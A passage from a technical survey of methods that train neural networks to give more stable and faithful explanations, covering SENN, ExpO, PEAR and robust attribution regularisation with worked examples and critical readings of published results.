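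This bound is hard to impose directly, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola derive a substitute from the chain rule. Write z = h(x) and suppose for a moment that the coefficients are constant, so that the output depends on x only through z. Then

∇ₓf = ∇_z f · J_h(x)

where J_h(x), the Jacobian, is the matrix of rates at which each concept changes with each input feature. If θ(x) really behaves like the coefficients of a linear model in the concepts, then ∇_z f equals θ(x). Putting θ(x) in its place gives a condition that a computer can check at any input, and the penalty is the amount by which the condition fails:

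‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ_h(x)‖

The total loss is the task loss, plus λ times this penalty, plus a smaller term for the autoencoder.

In the example f(x) = x₁x₂ with h(x) = x, the Jacobian is the identity matrix and the gradient at (2, 3) is (3, 2). The coefficients (3, 0) give a penalty of 2, and (0, 2) give a penalty of 3. A penalty of zero requires the coefficients (3, 2), but these give an output of 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12 instead of 6. No coefficients give both the correct output and a penalty of zero here, so the network has to compute a somewhat different function to satisfy the penalty.

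The penalty is only a proxy for the bound. By the product rule, the gradient of Σθᵢhᵢ has one part from changes in the concepts and another from changes in the coefficients. Subtracting θ(x)ᵀJ_h(x) removes the first part and leaves ‖Σ hᵢ(x)∇θᵢ(x)‖. This is zero when the coefficients are constant, but also when their changes cancel in the sum. For example, f(x) = √(x₁² + x₂²) with θ(x) = x / f(x) has a penalty of zero everywhere except at the origin. Yet its coefficients are (1, 0) at the point (0.01, 0) and (0, 1) at the nearby point (0, 0.01). A low penalty therefore doesn't guarantee stable explanations, so their stability needs a separate test.

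### The worst-case stability test

For each test input, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched nearby inputs for the one that gave the largest stability ratio. They compared SENN with LIME, SHAP, a method that hides patches of the input, and four methods based on gradients or similar backward passes, including Integrated Gradients. The ratio's denominator was the change in concepts for SENN and the change in the raw input for the other methods.

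SENN was consistently and substantially more stable than all the other methods. The search for worst cases probably didn't favour it, because SENN is differentiable and the search could follow its gradients, whereas the other methods could only be tested on a limited number of trial inputs. The units are a bigger problem for the comparison. On images, SENN's ratio divides by a change in learned concepts and the others divide by a change in pixels, so the numbers aren't on the same scale. The comparison is cleaner on tabular data, where h(x) = x, though coefficients and attributions can still differ in scale.

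Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola varied λ on two such tables, breast-cancer data and COMPAS. COMPAS holds records of people in the US criminal justice system, including a company's algorithmic scores for their risk of reoffending. A larger λ made explanations more stable. Stability traded off against accuracy, but some penalty often improved accuracy, which they think is because the penalty also discourages overfitting. In one COMPAS example, two people differed only in the race variable. The network trained with the penalty gave them consistent explanations, while the one trained without it gave less stable ones.

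### What the design costs in accuracy

Elbaghdadi, Hussain and colleagues (2020), four students at the University of Amsterdam, later rebuilt the method from scratch in *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. They reached similar accuracy on COMPAS and on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. The table compares their results with the original ones.

| Dataset | Model | Test accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
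| MNIST | SENN, λ = 0 | 99.11 |
| MNIST | SENN, the model used for the illustrations | 99.03 |
| MNIST | SENN, λ = 1 | 98.7 |
| MNIST | SENN, rebuilt by Elbaghdadi and colleagues | 98.9 |
| COMPAS | SENN | 82.02 |
| COMPAS | Logistic regression | 78.54 |
| COMPAS | SENN, rebuilt by Elbaghdadi and colleagues | 80.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | SENN | 78.56 |

On the 10,000 MNIST test images, the network makes about 130 errors with the strongest penalty instead of 89. That is a small increase, but MNIST is an easy dataset. On COMPAS, the design is compared only with a linear classifier, so we can't tell how its accuracy compares with that of an ordinary neural network. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider the CIFAR-10 result on par for a network of that size, but the ordinary network in Erion and colleagues' smoothness experiment reached 93% on the same dataset. Elbaghdadi and colleagues found that accuracy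 fell significantly more as λ rose than the original paper reported.

Plumb and colleagues give a much lower figure for MNIST, writing that SENN's structural constraints reduce accuracy to roughly 97%, against 99% for an ordinary network trained with their own method, ExpO. The same remark appears in a 2019 workshop version of their paper, but neither version cites a source for it or describes an experiment that supports it. The appendix of the longer paper describes the same MNIST experiment again but omits the figure. The figure may come from a network with a very strong penalty, or from the publicly available code, which according to Elbaghdadi and colleagues seems to contain a major bug. The rebuilt version reached 98.9%, so the architecture itself evidently doesn't lower accuracy on MNIST by two points.

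In a more informative comparison, Plumb and colleagues explained a SENN both with LIME, a post-hoc explainer, and with the network's own coefficients, over ten trials. The coefficients were far more accurate as local models of the network's output, with an average squared error of 0.000031 against 0.013 for LIME. However, they were less stable, with a mean squared change of 0.0021 against 0.00075 for LIME.

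### Stable coefficients, unstable concepts

A user of SENN sees both the concepts and the coefficients, but the penalty restrains only the coefficients. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, exploited this in a SENN that classified handwritten digits using 12 concepts. They searched for small changes to an image that would move its concept values towards those of a different digit without changing the prediction. In one case, they gave a 9 nearly the same concept values as a 2, while the network still classified it as a 9 and its coefficients hardly moved. Across the test set, altered images were typically closer in concept values to some image of another digit than unaltered images were to their nearest neighbour of the same digit. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3, which is visible if pixel values run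 from 0 to 1, but a person would still read the digit correctly.

The stability ratio doesn't detect this failure. Because the change in concepts is in the denominator, the ratio goes down when h(x) jumps and θ(x) stays the same. Zheng and colleagues also attacked PrototypeDL, a related network whose concepts are the distances from the input to 15 learned prototype images. Its coefficients are the same for every input, so its stability ratio is always 0, the best possible value. Yet they could alter an image of a 2 so that the network still answered 2 but the nearest prototype was a 0, which means the explanation would support the answer 2 by citing the image's similarity to a 0.

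They suggest either training h on attacked images or limiting how fast h(x) can change with x. The second would close the gap in the original requirement. If the concepts change at most M times as fast as the input, and the coefficients at most L times as fast as the concepts, then the coefficients change at most L × M times as fast as the input, so both the concepts and the coefficients in the explanation are stable.

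### What the coefficients leave unexplained

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested faithfulness by setting coefficients to zero one at a time and checking whether the probability of the predicted class fell most for the concepts with the highest scores. This avoids the unnatural images that deletion tests produce. But the network's output is the sum of the terms θᵢhᵢ, so removing concept i changes the class score by exactly θᵢhᵢ, and the design nearly guarantees good agreement between the concept scores and the drops in probability. Elbaghdadi and colleagues point out that a user should look at this product and not at θᵢ alone, because a positive coefficient on a concept with a negative value counts against the class.

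The test also doesn't show where the coefficients come from. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola rely mainly on θ(x) for the model's power. On CIFAR-10, the network that computes θ(x) takes the whole image as input and has five convolutional layers, while the one that computes the concepts has two. A user can learn that diagonal strokes counted strongly towards a 7 in one picture, but not why the network gave them that weight.

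### Whether the concepts mean anything to people

In the original MNIST example, one concept seems to represent diagonal strokes, which are common in 7s, and another seems to represent stylised 2s. On CIFAR-10, the concepts are mostly dominant colours and patterns such as stripes. One explanation helped to diagnose why the network misclassified a deer as a ship, apparently because a concept linked to blue backgrounds counted against the deer class.

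Elbaghdadi and colleagues found such examples hard to reproduce. In their version, explanations that made sense were rare and unrepresentative. They blame the way SENN learns and displays concepts. A sparse autoencoder limits how many concepts are active at once, but a single concept can still mix, say, thickness with roundness. Showing the images where a concept is strongest is also arbitrary, because the images where it is weakest could suggest a different meaning. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited* adds that the autoencoder must store details irrelevant to the prediction, such as the slant of handwriting.

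*Concept Activation Regions* (2022) made a more systematic check and got a better result. It compared the five concepts of a SENN trained on MNIST with four that people had defined (loop, vertical line, horizontal line and curvature), measuring how often a learned concept and a human one were relevant to the same images. Three of the learned concepts corresponded well to vertical lines, horizontal lines and loops, and the other two matched none of the four. Those two may still mean something that wasn't on the list, but a user would have no name for them.

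Gandini and Genoni judged SENN's explanations not meaningful, and those of Integrated Gradients and LIME more faithful and easier to interpret, in *Evaluating Explainable AI. A Comparative Study of SENN, IG, and LIME*, a 2024–2025 course project at the University of Trento. Their judgement is mainly qualitative, and it isn't fully independent of the earlier criticism because they built on the Amsterdam code. Their network scored 98.9% on ordinary MNIST but 34% on a version with a misleading cue. Integrated Gradients and LIME showed that it relied on the cue, so a self-explaining design evidently doesn't stop a network from learning a shortcut.

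### Later designs

Most successors to SENN try to improve its concepts. Elbaghdadi and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with a variational one, which encodes each input as a probability distribution and encourages the concepts to vary independently. They could then display a concept by changing its value and decoding the results as a row of digits that grew wider or tilted further, but some concepts still overlapped. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited* used two variational autoencoders, one for handwriting style and one for concepts. Its accuracy was comparable to SENN's, and digits decoded from slightly altered concept values looked more realistic, but the concepts weren't clearly less entangled. To make concepts more readable, *C-SENN* (2022) uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell matching pairs of inputs from non-matching ones.

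*Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock et al., 2024) simplifies the coefficients instead. Each class uses five features on average, and each feature counts as positive, negative or neutral for that class. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025) still uses the original form, with the same penalty, in a system that allocates resources in mobile networks.

*FaCT* (2025) does not need a separate network to choose the coefficients. Each layer of its underlying network multiplies its input by a matrix that depends on that input, so the layers together amount to one such matrix, which reproduces the class scores exactly. Because the layers determine the coefficients, the free choice between (3, 0) and (0, 2) in the earlier example disappears. But the coefficients can still change abruptly between similar inputs, even though they reproduce the scores exactly.

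## Training ordinary networks to be easier to explain

SENN produces its own explanations only because of its special architecture. Plumb and colleagues wanted better explanations for networks of any design, so their method, ExpO (Explanation-based Optimization), changes only the training loss. The trained network still needs a post-hoc explainer such as LIME.

If the network's output curves sharply near an input, LIME's linear model fits badly there, and its coefficients wrongly predict what happens when a feature changes. ExpO penalises the network for the error of a local linear fit.

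### The fidelity penalty

Because LIME itself is hard to use during training, Plumb and colleagues use a simpler fit. For each training example x, the procedure is:

1. Draw m random neighbours x′₁, …, x′ₘ by adding Gaussian noise to the features of x.
2. Compute the network's output f(x′ⱼ) for each neighbour.
3. Find the linear model with coefficients β that fits these outputs best, by least squares.
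4. Take the average squared error of that fit, (1/m) Σⱼ (f(x′ⱼ) − β·x′ⱼ)², as the penalty.

Suppose a network with one feature computes f(x) = x², the training example is x = 1, and the neighbours are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The outputs are 0.25, 1 and 2.25, and the best straight line through them gives 0.17, 1.17 and 2.17. The penalty is 0.014. Training reduces the penalty by lowering the two outer outputs and raising the middle one, which straightens the curve. A steep line such as f(x) = 100x has no penalty, so ExpO doesn't push the network towards small gradients.

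The penalty also does little to reduce fine ripples like those in the earlier example, x + 0.01 sin(100x), because they barely affect how well a line fits. ExpO therefore may not help someone who reads raw input gradients.

A linear model with d features can usually fit d points exactly, so the penalty is zero unless there are more neighbours than features. The computation needed for the fit grows with the cube of d. A faster version, ExpO-1D, picks one feature at random, varies only that feature, and penalises the error of a straight line fitted along it, so a few neighbours are enough. On a dataset with 90 features, this doubled the speed of each training step.

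The one-dimensional penalty takes less compute but misses interactions between features. The function f(x) = x₁x₂ is a straight line as either feature varies alone, so its one-dimensional penalty is always zero, even though the effect of x₁ depends on x₂. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, the full penalty for this function would be about 0.06.

### Results on tables of data

Plumb and colleagues tested both versions on seven regression datasets, with 20 training runs on each. They explained the networks with LIME and with MAPLE, which also fits local linear models but uses an ensemble of decision trees to choose which points count as neighbours. In the table, error is the mean squared error after rescaling the target to a variance of 1, so a model that always predicts the average would score about 1. The fidelity columns are for LIME's explanations of test points, and lower is better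 in every column.

| Dataset | Error: ordinary | Error: ExpO | Error: ExpO-1D | LIME fidelity: ordinary | LIME fidelity: ExpO | LIME fidelity: ExpO-1D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cars | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.041 | 0.011 | 0.029 |
| Communities | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.110 | 0.079 | 0.080 |
| Bike rentals | 0.001 | 0.000002 | 0.0058 | 0.0012 | 0.00004 | 0.0010 |
| Housing | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.140 | 0.057 | 0.064 |
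| Music | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.112 | 0.066 | 0.080 |
| Red wine | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.033 | 0.0025 | 0.0029 |
| Songs | 0.583 | 0.557 | 0.548 | 0.117 | 0.029 | 0.0575 |

The full penalty reduced LIME's fidelity error by 28% to 97%. LIME's explanations also became more stable, even though the penalty doesn't target stability, and their mean squared change fell by 74% to 97%. Plumb and colleagues say the smallest improvements were around 25%, but a few of their fidelity figures for communities and music improved by only 18% to 23%. They report lower prediction error on communities, bike rentals and songs, and similar error on the other datasets.

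ExpO-1D usually improved explanations less. Its error was higher than the ordinary network's on the communities and bike rentals datasets. However, the bike data are so close to linear that every error on them is tiny, and ExpO-1D's error there varied widely between runs.

The eighth dataset covers 9,104 hospital patients, and the task is to predict who will die in hospital. Accuracy was 83.0% for the ordinary network, 83.4% with the full penalty and 82.0% with ExpO-1D. The full penalty cut LIME's fidelity error by almost three-quarters and MAPLE's by about half.

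These gains came with little loss of accuracy, partly because Plumb and colleagues chose λ by prediction error on validation data. A larger λ can reduce accuracy considerably. On breast-cancer data, a network with a λ chosen for accuracy scored 99%, and LIME's fidelity error was 0.1. A much larger λ reduced the fidelity error to 0.0035 but lowered accuracy to 92%. A SENN on the same data also scored 92%, but LIME's fidelity error for it was nearly four times as high.

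Two standard penalties that keep a network's weights small had almost no effect on the explanation measures, so smaller weights alone don't account for ExpO's gains. In sample explanations for five red wines, LIME's coefficient for sulphates ranged from 0.13 to 0.38 in the ordinary network, but only from 0.16 to 0.18 in the ExpO network. The ExpO network's coefficient for alcohol was 0.30 for all five. If the explanation is nearly the same for every wine, the network is nearly a linear model.

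The ExpO network was no less accurate than the ordinary network, so the curvature it lost evidently wasn't useful. A plain linear regression might therefore have done just as well, but the main results don't include one. The ExpO network also gave more weight to volatile acidity and less to sulphates than the ordinary one, so the penalty changed what the network learned about wine as well as how easily LIME could describe the network.

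### The user study

Plumb and colleagues also tested whether better fidelity and stability make explanations more useful to people. Their task imitated the situation of someone who dislikes a model's decision and wants to know what to change. Participants changed one feature of a house at a time, by a fixed amount, to raise its predicted price into a target range. The explanation listed how much each change should raise the predicted price, and participants saw a new prediction and explanation after every step.

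The two networks appeared side by side in random order, with the same starting house. The interface hid the feature names so that participants could not use prior knowledge about houses. Each participant completed five rounds with both networks.

The researchers recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They took the longest 1% of rounds to be random clicking, so they removed the six people who had such a round and analysed the other 54.

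| Result | Ordinary network | ExpO network | No preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average steps to reach the target | 11.45 | 8.00 | n/a |
| Participants who found its explanations more useful | 11 | 28 | 15 |
| Participants who said it better matched their expectations | 11 | 26 | 17 |

The difference in steps is significant (p = 0.001). The p-values for usefulness and expectations, 0.012 and 0.042, are for comparisons with an even three-way split. A simple program using only the explanations to choose its steps also finished sooner with the ExpO network. Most participants who preferred ExpO said that the price changed as the explanation had predicted. Those who preferred the ordinary network mostly said that it let them reach the target quickly. Plumb and colleagues suspect that its erratic jumps sometimes landed in the target range by luck.

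This is good evidence that higher fidelity helps people who want to change a prediction. However, the task nearly measures fidelity directly, because a step doesn't work as expected when the explanation is wrong about its effect. The feature names were hidden, so participants could base their expectations only on the explanations and the prices they had already seen. The study therefore doesn't show whether the explanations agreed with what people know about houses, or whether the explanations would help anyone notice that a model is wrong.

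### The stability penalty

Plumb and colleagues don't use the fidelity penalty for images, because users can't reason about what a change in a single pixel means. For these they have another penalty, which they call ExpO-Stability:

(1/m) Σⱼ (f(x′ⱼ) − f(x))²

Despite its name, the formula limits how much the output changes between neighbours. Stability is about how much the attribution changes, and the formula contains no attribution. For example, the line f(x) = 2x has perfectly stable attributions, but its penalty at x = 1 is 0.67 when the neighbours are at 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The function 0.01 sin(100x) has a penalty of at most 0.0004, even though its gradient swings between −1 and 1.

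When the noise is small, the penalty is roughly the variance of the noise times the squared length of the gradient. It therefore mainly shrinks gradients, much like the penalty Ross and Doshi-Velez studied, which applies to every input gradient.

On MNIST, the penalty reduced the mean squared change of the saliency maps from 6.94 to 0.0008, and accuracy was 99% with or without it. Making the gradients 93 times smaller would produce the same drop without changing the pattern in any map, so the drop alone is weak evidence that the maps improved. The pattern probably did change, because Plumb and colleagues thought that the maps looked much better and focused on the presence or absence of certain pen strokes, but they report no measure for these maps that ignores scale.

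Yoshikawa and Iwata (2023), in *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers*, later adapted both ExpO penalties to photographs and tested whether they made explanations more faithful. They compared these penalties with one of their own, which directly rewards good insertion and deletion scores and uses soft masks instead of abrupt ones to make those scores differentiable. LIME's linear fit has an exact formula, so they could differentiate through LIME during training, using 200 altered copies of each image.

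Neither ExpO penalty was suitable for improving the insertion and deletion scores. Yoshikawa and Iwata also counted how often both scores improved after further training, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Both improved for 57.8% of the images with the new penalty, 41.9% with the stability penalty, 38.7% with the fidelity penalty and 34.6% with no penalty. These explanations came from Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heat map from one of the network's inner layers.

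A method trained on insertion and deletion scores should score best on them, so sensitivity-n is a fairer comparison because none of the methods trained on it. It hides random parts of an image and checks whether their attributions add up to the resulting loss of confidence. The new penalty also helped on this measure, while the ExpO penalties did not. The fidelity penalty was never intended for images, but the result is still a warning that an explanation can improve on one measure without becoming more faithful on another.

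### When explainers disagree

Different explainers often give different explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use such tools at work. Almost always, 22 of them ran more than one explainer on a prediction, and 21 had often seen explainers disagree. All but one thought that scores weren't comparable across methods. They cared whether the methods agreed on the top features, their order and their signs. One described a loan denial in which a bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

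The researchers found that explainers often disagreed. For a classifier of news articles, they compared the 11 highest-scoring words from each pair of explainers, and in most cases fewer than 10% of these words had the same rank in both. For photographs, agreement depended on the unit being scored. LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on superpixels, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had a correlation of 0.001 on pixels.

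Some disagreement between explanation methods arises because they measure different things, whatever the network. Take the linear model f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 5. The gradient gives scores of 3 and 1, ranking the first feature higher. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 3 and 5, ranking the second feature higher, and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives the same scores. The gradient measures the effect of a small change, while the other two methods measure a contribution relative to zero. On the COMPAS data, Krishna and colleagues found that gradients agreed with SmoothGrad and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Disagreement was also at least as strong for a neural network as for logistic regression, so the model's complexity may contribute as well.

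Practitioners have no good way to choose when explanations conflict. In a second study, 25 people compared conflicting explanations of COMPAS predictions. About a third of their reasons for choosing one were that its method was inherently better, for example because of its theory or because its paper was more recent. About another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations whether or not they are faithful. Of the 14 participants who had faced such conflicts at work, half relied on personal rules of thumb and five had no way of resolving them.

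One response is to combine the explanations afterwards. *Fighting the disagreement in Explainable Machine Learning with consensus* (Banegas-Luna, Martínez-Cortés and Pérez-Sánchez, 2023) proposes a formula for merging attributions that accounts for the models' accuracy and the probabilities they assign. For text summaries, *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) explores explaining a text in segments to reduce disagreement. Both approaches leave the underlying model unchanged.

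### Training for agreement

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, change the model instead. Their method, PEAR (Post hoc Explainer Agreement Regularization), computes two attributions of each training example, E₁ and E₂, and rewards the network when they correlate:

L = (1 − λ) × task loss − λ × [μ s(E₁, E₂) + (1 − μ) p(E₁, E₂)]

Here p is the Pearson correlation of the scores, and s is the Spearman correlation of their absolute values. Both λ and μ lie between 0 and 1. The plus sign before the second λ in the published formula is presumably a misprint, because minimising that version would make the explainers disagree.

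Either correlation can be misleading on its own. The attributions (10, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and (10, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3) have a Pearson correlation above 0.99, because the first feature dominates, but a Spearman correlation of only 0.2. The attributions (3, 2, 1) and (−3, −2, −1) have the same ranks by absolute value, so the Spearman term s is 1, but all their signs are opposite and the Pearson term p is −1. Schwarzschild and colleagues mostly set μ to 0.75. They use a smooth approximation of the ranks during training because exact ranks aren't differentiable.

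The loss uses two explainers, the input gradient and Integrated Gradients. The paper describes Integrated Gradients as the average gradient along the path, without multiplying by the input's distance from the baseline. In that form, the two explainers agree on a linear model, so any disagreement between them comes from curvature.

The tests used ordinary networks with three hidden layers on three classification datasets (bank marketing, California housing and electricity), each with six or seven features. The agreement figures below show pairwise rank agreement, the share of feature pairs that two explainers put in the same order, which would be 50% by chance. On California housing, agreement between the two explainers in the loss rose from 87% to 96% on test data. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME rose from 56% to 79%, which is more impressive because the pair started barely above chance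 and neither explainer was in the loss.

| Dataset | Linear model | Ordinary network | PEAR, λ = 0.5 | PEAR, λ = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank marketing | 74.4 | 79.1 | 79.0 | 77.9 |
| California housing | 81.5 | 84.9 | 83.2 | 82.5 |
| Electricity | 73.3 | 81.3 | 80.1 | 79.0 |

The table gives percent accuracy, with μ = 0.75 for PEAR. Schwarzschild and colleagues consider a loss of accuracy acceptable as long as the network still beats a linear model, which is already easy to explain. By that standard, the loss is small for bank marketing and electricity. For California housing, the network loses about half of its advantage over the linear model at λ = 0.5. With only the Pearson term and the same λ, accuracy there was 80.3%, so the linear model would have been the better choice.

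Explainers could also agree because they have all become uninformative. To check this, the researchers doubled the number of features by adding random ones and counted how often a random feature reached an explanation's top five. That rate fell from 11.8% to 9.1% for LIME on the electricity data, and from 43.1% to 0.1% for SmoothGrad on bank marketing. But on California housing it rose for five of the six explainers, including from 8.7% to 20.4% for SHAP. Ranking features by chance would put a random feature in the top five about 98% of the time, so the explanations still carry information. The test can't detect an explanation that puts the useful features in the wrong order.

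*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) found that when equally accurate models have similar explanations, those explanations tend to be closer to the true structure of the data. That finding is about agreement between models, whereas PEAR trains a single model so that different explainers agree about it. Schwarzschild and colleagues did not run a user study, and they say it is not yet known whether people would make better judgements about models trained with PEAR.

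### Whether the networks simply became linear

A network could satisfy PEAR by becoming a linear model, so Schwarzschild and colleagues measured how linear their networks were. They fitted a linear regression to each network's outputs on a plane through three random test points, recorded the regression's average error, and repeated this for ten planes. On the electricity data, the error fell as λ rose, so PEAR made the networks more linear. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022) compared three other methods, which train for robust explanations, and found that all three smoothed the boundary between classes and two also made the network locally linear.

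Schwarzschild and colleagues then trained networks without PEAR but with stronger weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small. The linear fit improved by a similar amount, but agreement between the explainers barely increased. They conclude that linearity alone isn't enough to make explainers agree. That conclusion can't extend to fully linear models, because the two explainers in PEAR's loss must agree on them.

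One possible reason for the result is that weight decay straightens the overall shape of the function but leaves fine ripples, which hardly affect the linear fit. PEAR acts on the gradients, so it has to remove the ripples too.

A penalty that makes a network more linear may also change which features it relies on, as ExpO did with the wines. The network's explanations may then name different features from the ones the ordinary network used. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared attributions from different types of model. Attributions from three methods that build ensembles of decision trees in similar ways had rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.73 with one another. Between tree models and logistic regression, which is linear, the correlation was only 0.40 to 0.43.

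## Attributions that survive worst-case small changes

ExpO samples neighbours at random, so its penalties reflect what usually happens near an input. A rare change that shifts the whole heat map while the picture looks the same would hardly affect them. But some people have a reason to look for such a change. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* gives the example of credit scoring, where a user could alter an input so that the decision seems to rest on forbidden features. The strictest form of stability is to survive the worst invisible change, since an explanation that does so also survives all the others. In *Robust Attribution Regularization*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) built the search for the worst change into training.

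### Searching for the worst change during training

For each training image x, their loss is

ℓ(x) + λ × max s(IG(x, x′))

Here ℓ is the task loss, the maximum runs over all images x′ within a small distance ε of x, and s measures the size of an attribution. IG(x, x′) is Integrated Gradients, except that it explains the loss instead of the class score and its path starts at x instead of a black picture. It therefore divides the change in loss from x to x′ among the pixels. If the path from a black picture to x′ runs through x, each pixel's share is also the amount by which its attribution changes.

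In each training step, an attack first takes several gradient steps from x, staying within ε of x, to find an x′ with a large penalty. The training algorithm then holds x′ fixed and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss. Both the attack and the weight update need second derivatives.

Chen and colleagues tested two versions. IG-NORM measures size by adding up the absolute values of the attributions:

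ℓ(x) + λ × max ‖IG(x, x′)‖₁

IG-SUM-NORM adds the plain sum of the attributions to β times the sum of their absolute values, with λ = 1. By completeness, the plain sum is ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x), so the loss simplifies to

max [ℓ(x′) + β ‖IG(x, x′)‖₁]

At β = 0, the objective is just the highest task loss near x. This is ordinary adversarial training, the standard defence against adversarial examples, which trains a network on the worst nearby version of each image. Adversarial training therefore restrains attributions only through their sum, so a rise in one pixel's score can cancel a fall in another's.

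Suppose part of the loss is a fine ripple, 0.01 sin(100(x₁ − x₂)), and the two pixels start out equal. The ripple can raise the loss by at most 0.01, so adversarial training barely penalises it. But if both pixels rise by 0.1, their attributions are +0.1 and −0.1. These sum to zero, but IG-NORM adds their absolute values, which gives 0.2, so it penalises the ripple at least twenty times as much as adversarial training does.

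Chen and colleagues proved that the two objectives coincide in a network with only one layer. In such a network, an attacker can choose the direction of each pixel's change so that every change raises the loss and none cancel out. They also showed that replacing the integral with a single gradient at x gives the older penalty on input gradients.

### What the penalty gained and what it cost

The experiments used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small clothing pictures), GTSRB (traffic signs) and Flower (flower photographs). Chen and colleagues ran the attack of Ghorbani and colleagues, which alters an image to disturb its Integrated Gradients map without changing the prediction. Overlap in the table is the share of the top 100 pixels (1,000 for Flower) that remain in the top group after the attack. Accuracy under attack was measured with a different attack, designed to cause wrong predictions.

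| Dataset | Training | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Overlap (%) | Kendall correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.17 | 0.00 | 46.6 | 0.18 |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.40 | 92.47 | 62.6 | 0.24 |
| MNIST | IG-NORM | 98.74 | 81.43 | 71.4 | 0.28 |
| MNIST | IG-SUM-NORM | 98.34 | 88.17 | 72.5 | 0.31 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 90.86 | 0.01 | 39.0 | 0.46 |
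| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial | 85.73 | 73.01 | 46.1 | 0.63 |
| Fashion-MNIST | IG-NORM | 85.13 | 65.95 | 59.2 | 0.62 |
| Fashion-MNIST | IG-SUM-NORM | 85.44 | 70.26 | 72.1 | 0.67 |
| GTSRB | Ordinary | 98.57 | 21.05 | 54.2 | 0.68 |
| GTSRB | Adversarial | 97.59 | 83.24 | 68.9 | 0.75 |
| GTSRB | IG-NORM | 97.02 | 75.24 | 74.8 | 0.76 |
| GTSRB | IG-SUM-NORM | 95.68 | 77.12 | 74.0 | 0.77 |
| Flower | Ordinary | 86.76 | 0.00 | 8.1 | 0.50 |
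| Flower | Adversarial | 83.82 | 41.91 | 55.9 | 0.78 |
| Flower | IG-NORM | 85.29 | 24.26 | 64.7 | 0.76 |
| Flower | IG-SUM-NORM | 82.35 | 47.06 | 66.3 | 0.80 |

IG-SUM-NORM increased the overlap on every dataset, most of all on Flower, where the attack had changed almost all of the ordinary network's top 1,000. Chen and colleagues call the loss of accuracy very small, which is fair for MNIST, but the share of misclassified images grew from 9% to 15% on Fashion-MNIST and tripled on GTSRB. The Flower percentages are all multiples of 1/136, so that test set probably had 136 photographs, in which case IG-SUM-NORM misclassified six more of them than the ordinary network did.

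Adversarial training alone achieved 62% of IG-SUM-NORM's improvement in overlap on MNIST, 74% on GTSRB and 82% on Flower. The attribution term contributed most of the gain only on Fashion-MNIST. Adversarial training also accounts for most of the lost accuracy, except on GTSRB. Adding the attribution term to adversarial training would therefore lower accuracy by at most two more points. IG-NORM is less clearly an improvement over adversarial training, because its Kendall correlation is slightly lower on two of the four datasets.

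Chen and colleagues measured overlap only on images that each network classified correctly, so a less accurate network was tested on fewer and probably easier images. This difference can't explain much of the gain. Even if the ordinary network had zero overlap on all the extra Fashion-MNIST images it classified correctly, leaving them out would raise its average only from 39% to about 41%.

A more serious limitation is that training never reduced the penalty very far. When training on MNIST stopped, the task loss was about 1, but the attribution term was still between 10 and 20. Chen and colleagues suspect that the second derivatives become numerically unstable in deep networks, or that the networks' design is unsuitable. The table therefore shows the effect of a partly minimised penalty, and better optimisation might make attributions more stable or reduce accuracy further.

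Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2020), in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness*, object that this penalty treats a given change in attribution the same whether or not the pixel is important, and that it ignores the attributions for wrong classes. They add two terms. The first concentrates the attribution for the right class on a few pixels and spreads out the attribution for the most likely wrong class. The second penalizes a change in full when it moves a pixel's attribution towards the opposite sign, but multiplies the change by the original attribution when the attribution grows in its original direction.

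They report gains of about 3% to 9% over earlier methods on the same four datasets. Oddly, if a background pixel's attribution rises from 0.01 to 0.11, the second term adds a penalty of only 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, although a rise like that can bring the pixel into the top 100.

### Why attributions swing

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, looked for the cause of the instability. They first showed that an attacker can choose the new explanation freely. For example, they made barely visible changes to a photograph of a dog so that its heat map matched that of a cat, while the network's output stayed nearly constant. This worked for all six explanation methods they tested.

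Their explanation is geometric. All the inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it changes the gradient's direction a lot without changing the output. ReLU networks consist of linear pieces, so their surfaces have kinks. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the prediction of such a network is piecewise linear, but its attribution is piecewise constant and jumps between pieces.

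For example, a ReLU network can compute the larger of two pixel values, max(x₁, x₂), as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Its gradient is (1, 0) at (1.00, 0.99) and (0, 1) at (0.99, 1.00). The output is 1.00 at both points, but all the credit has moved from one pixel to the other.

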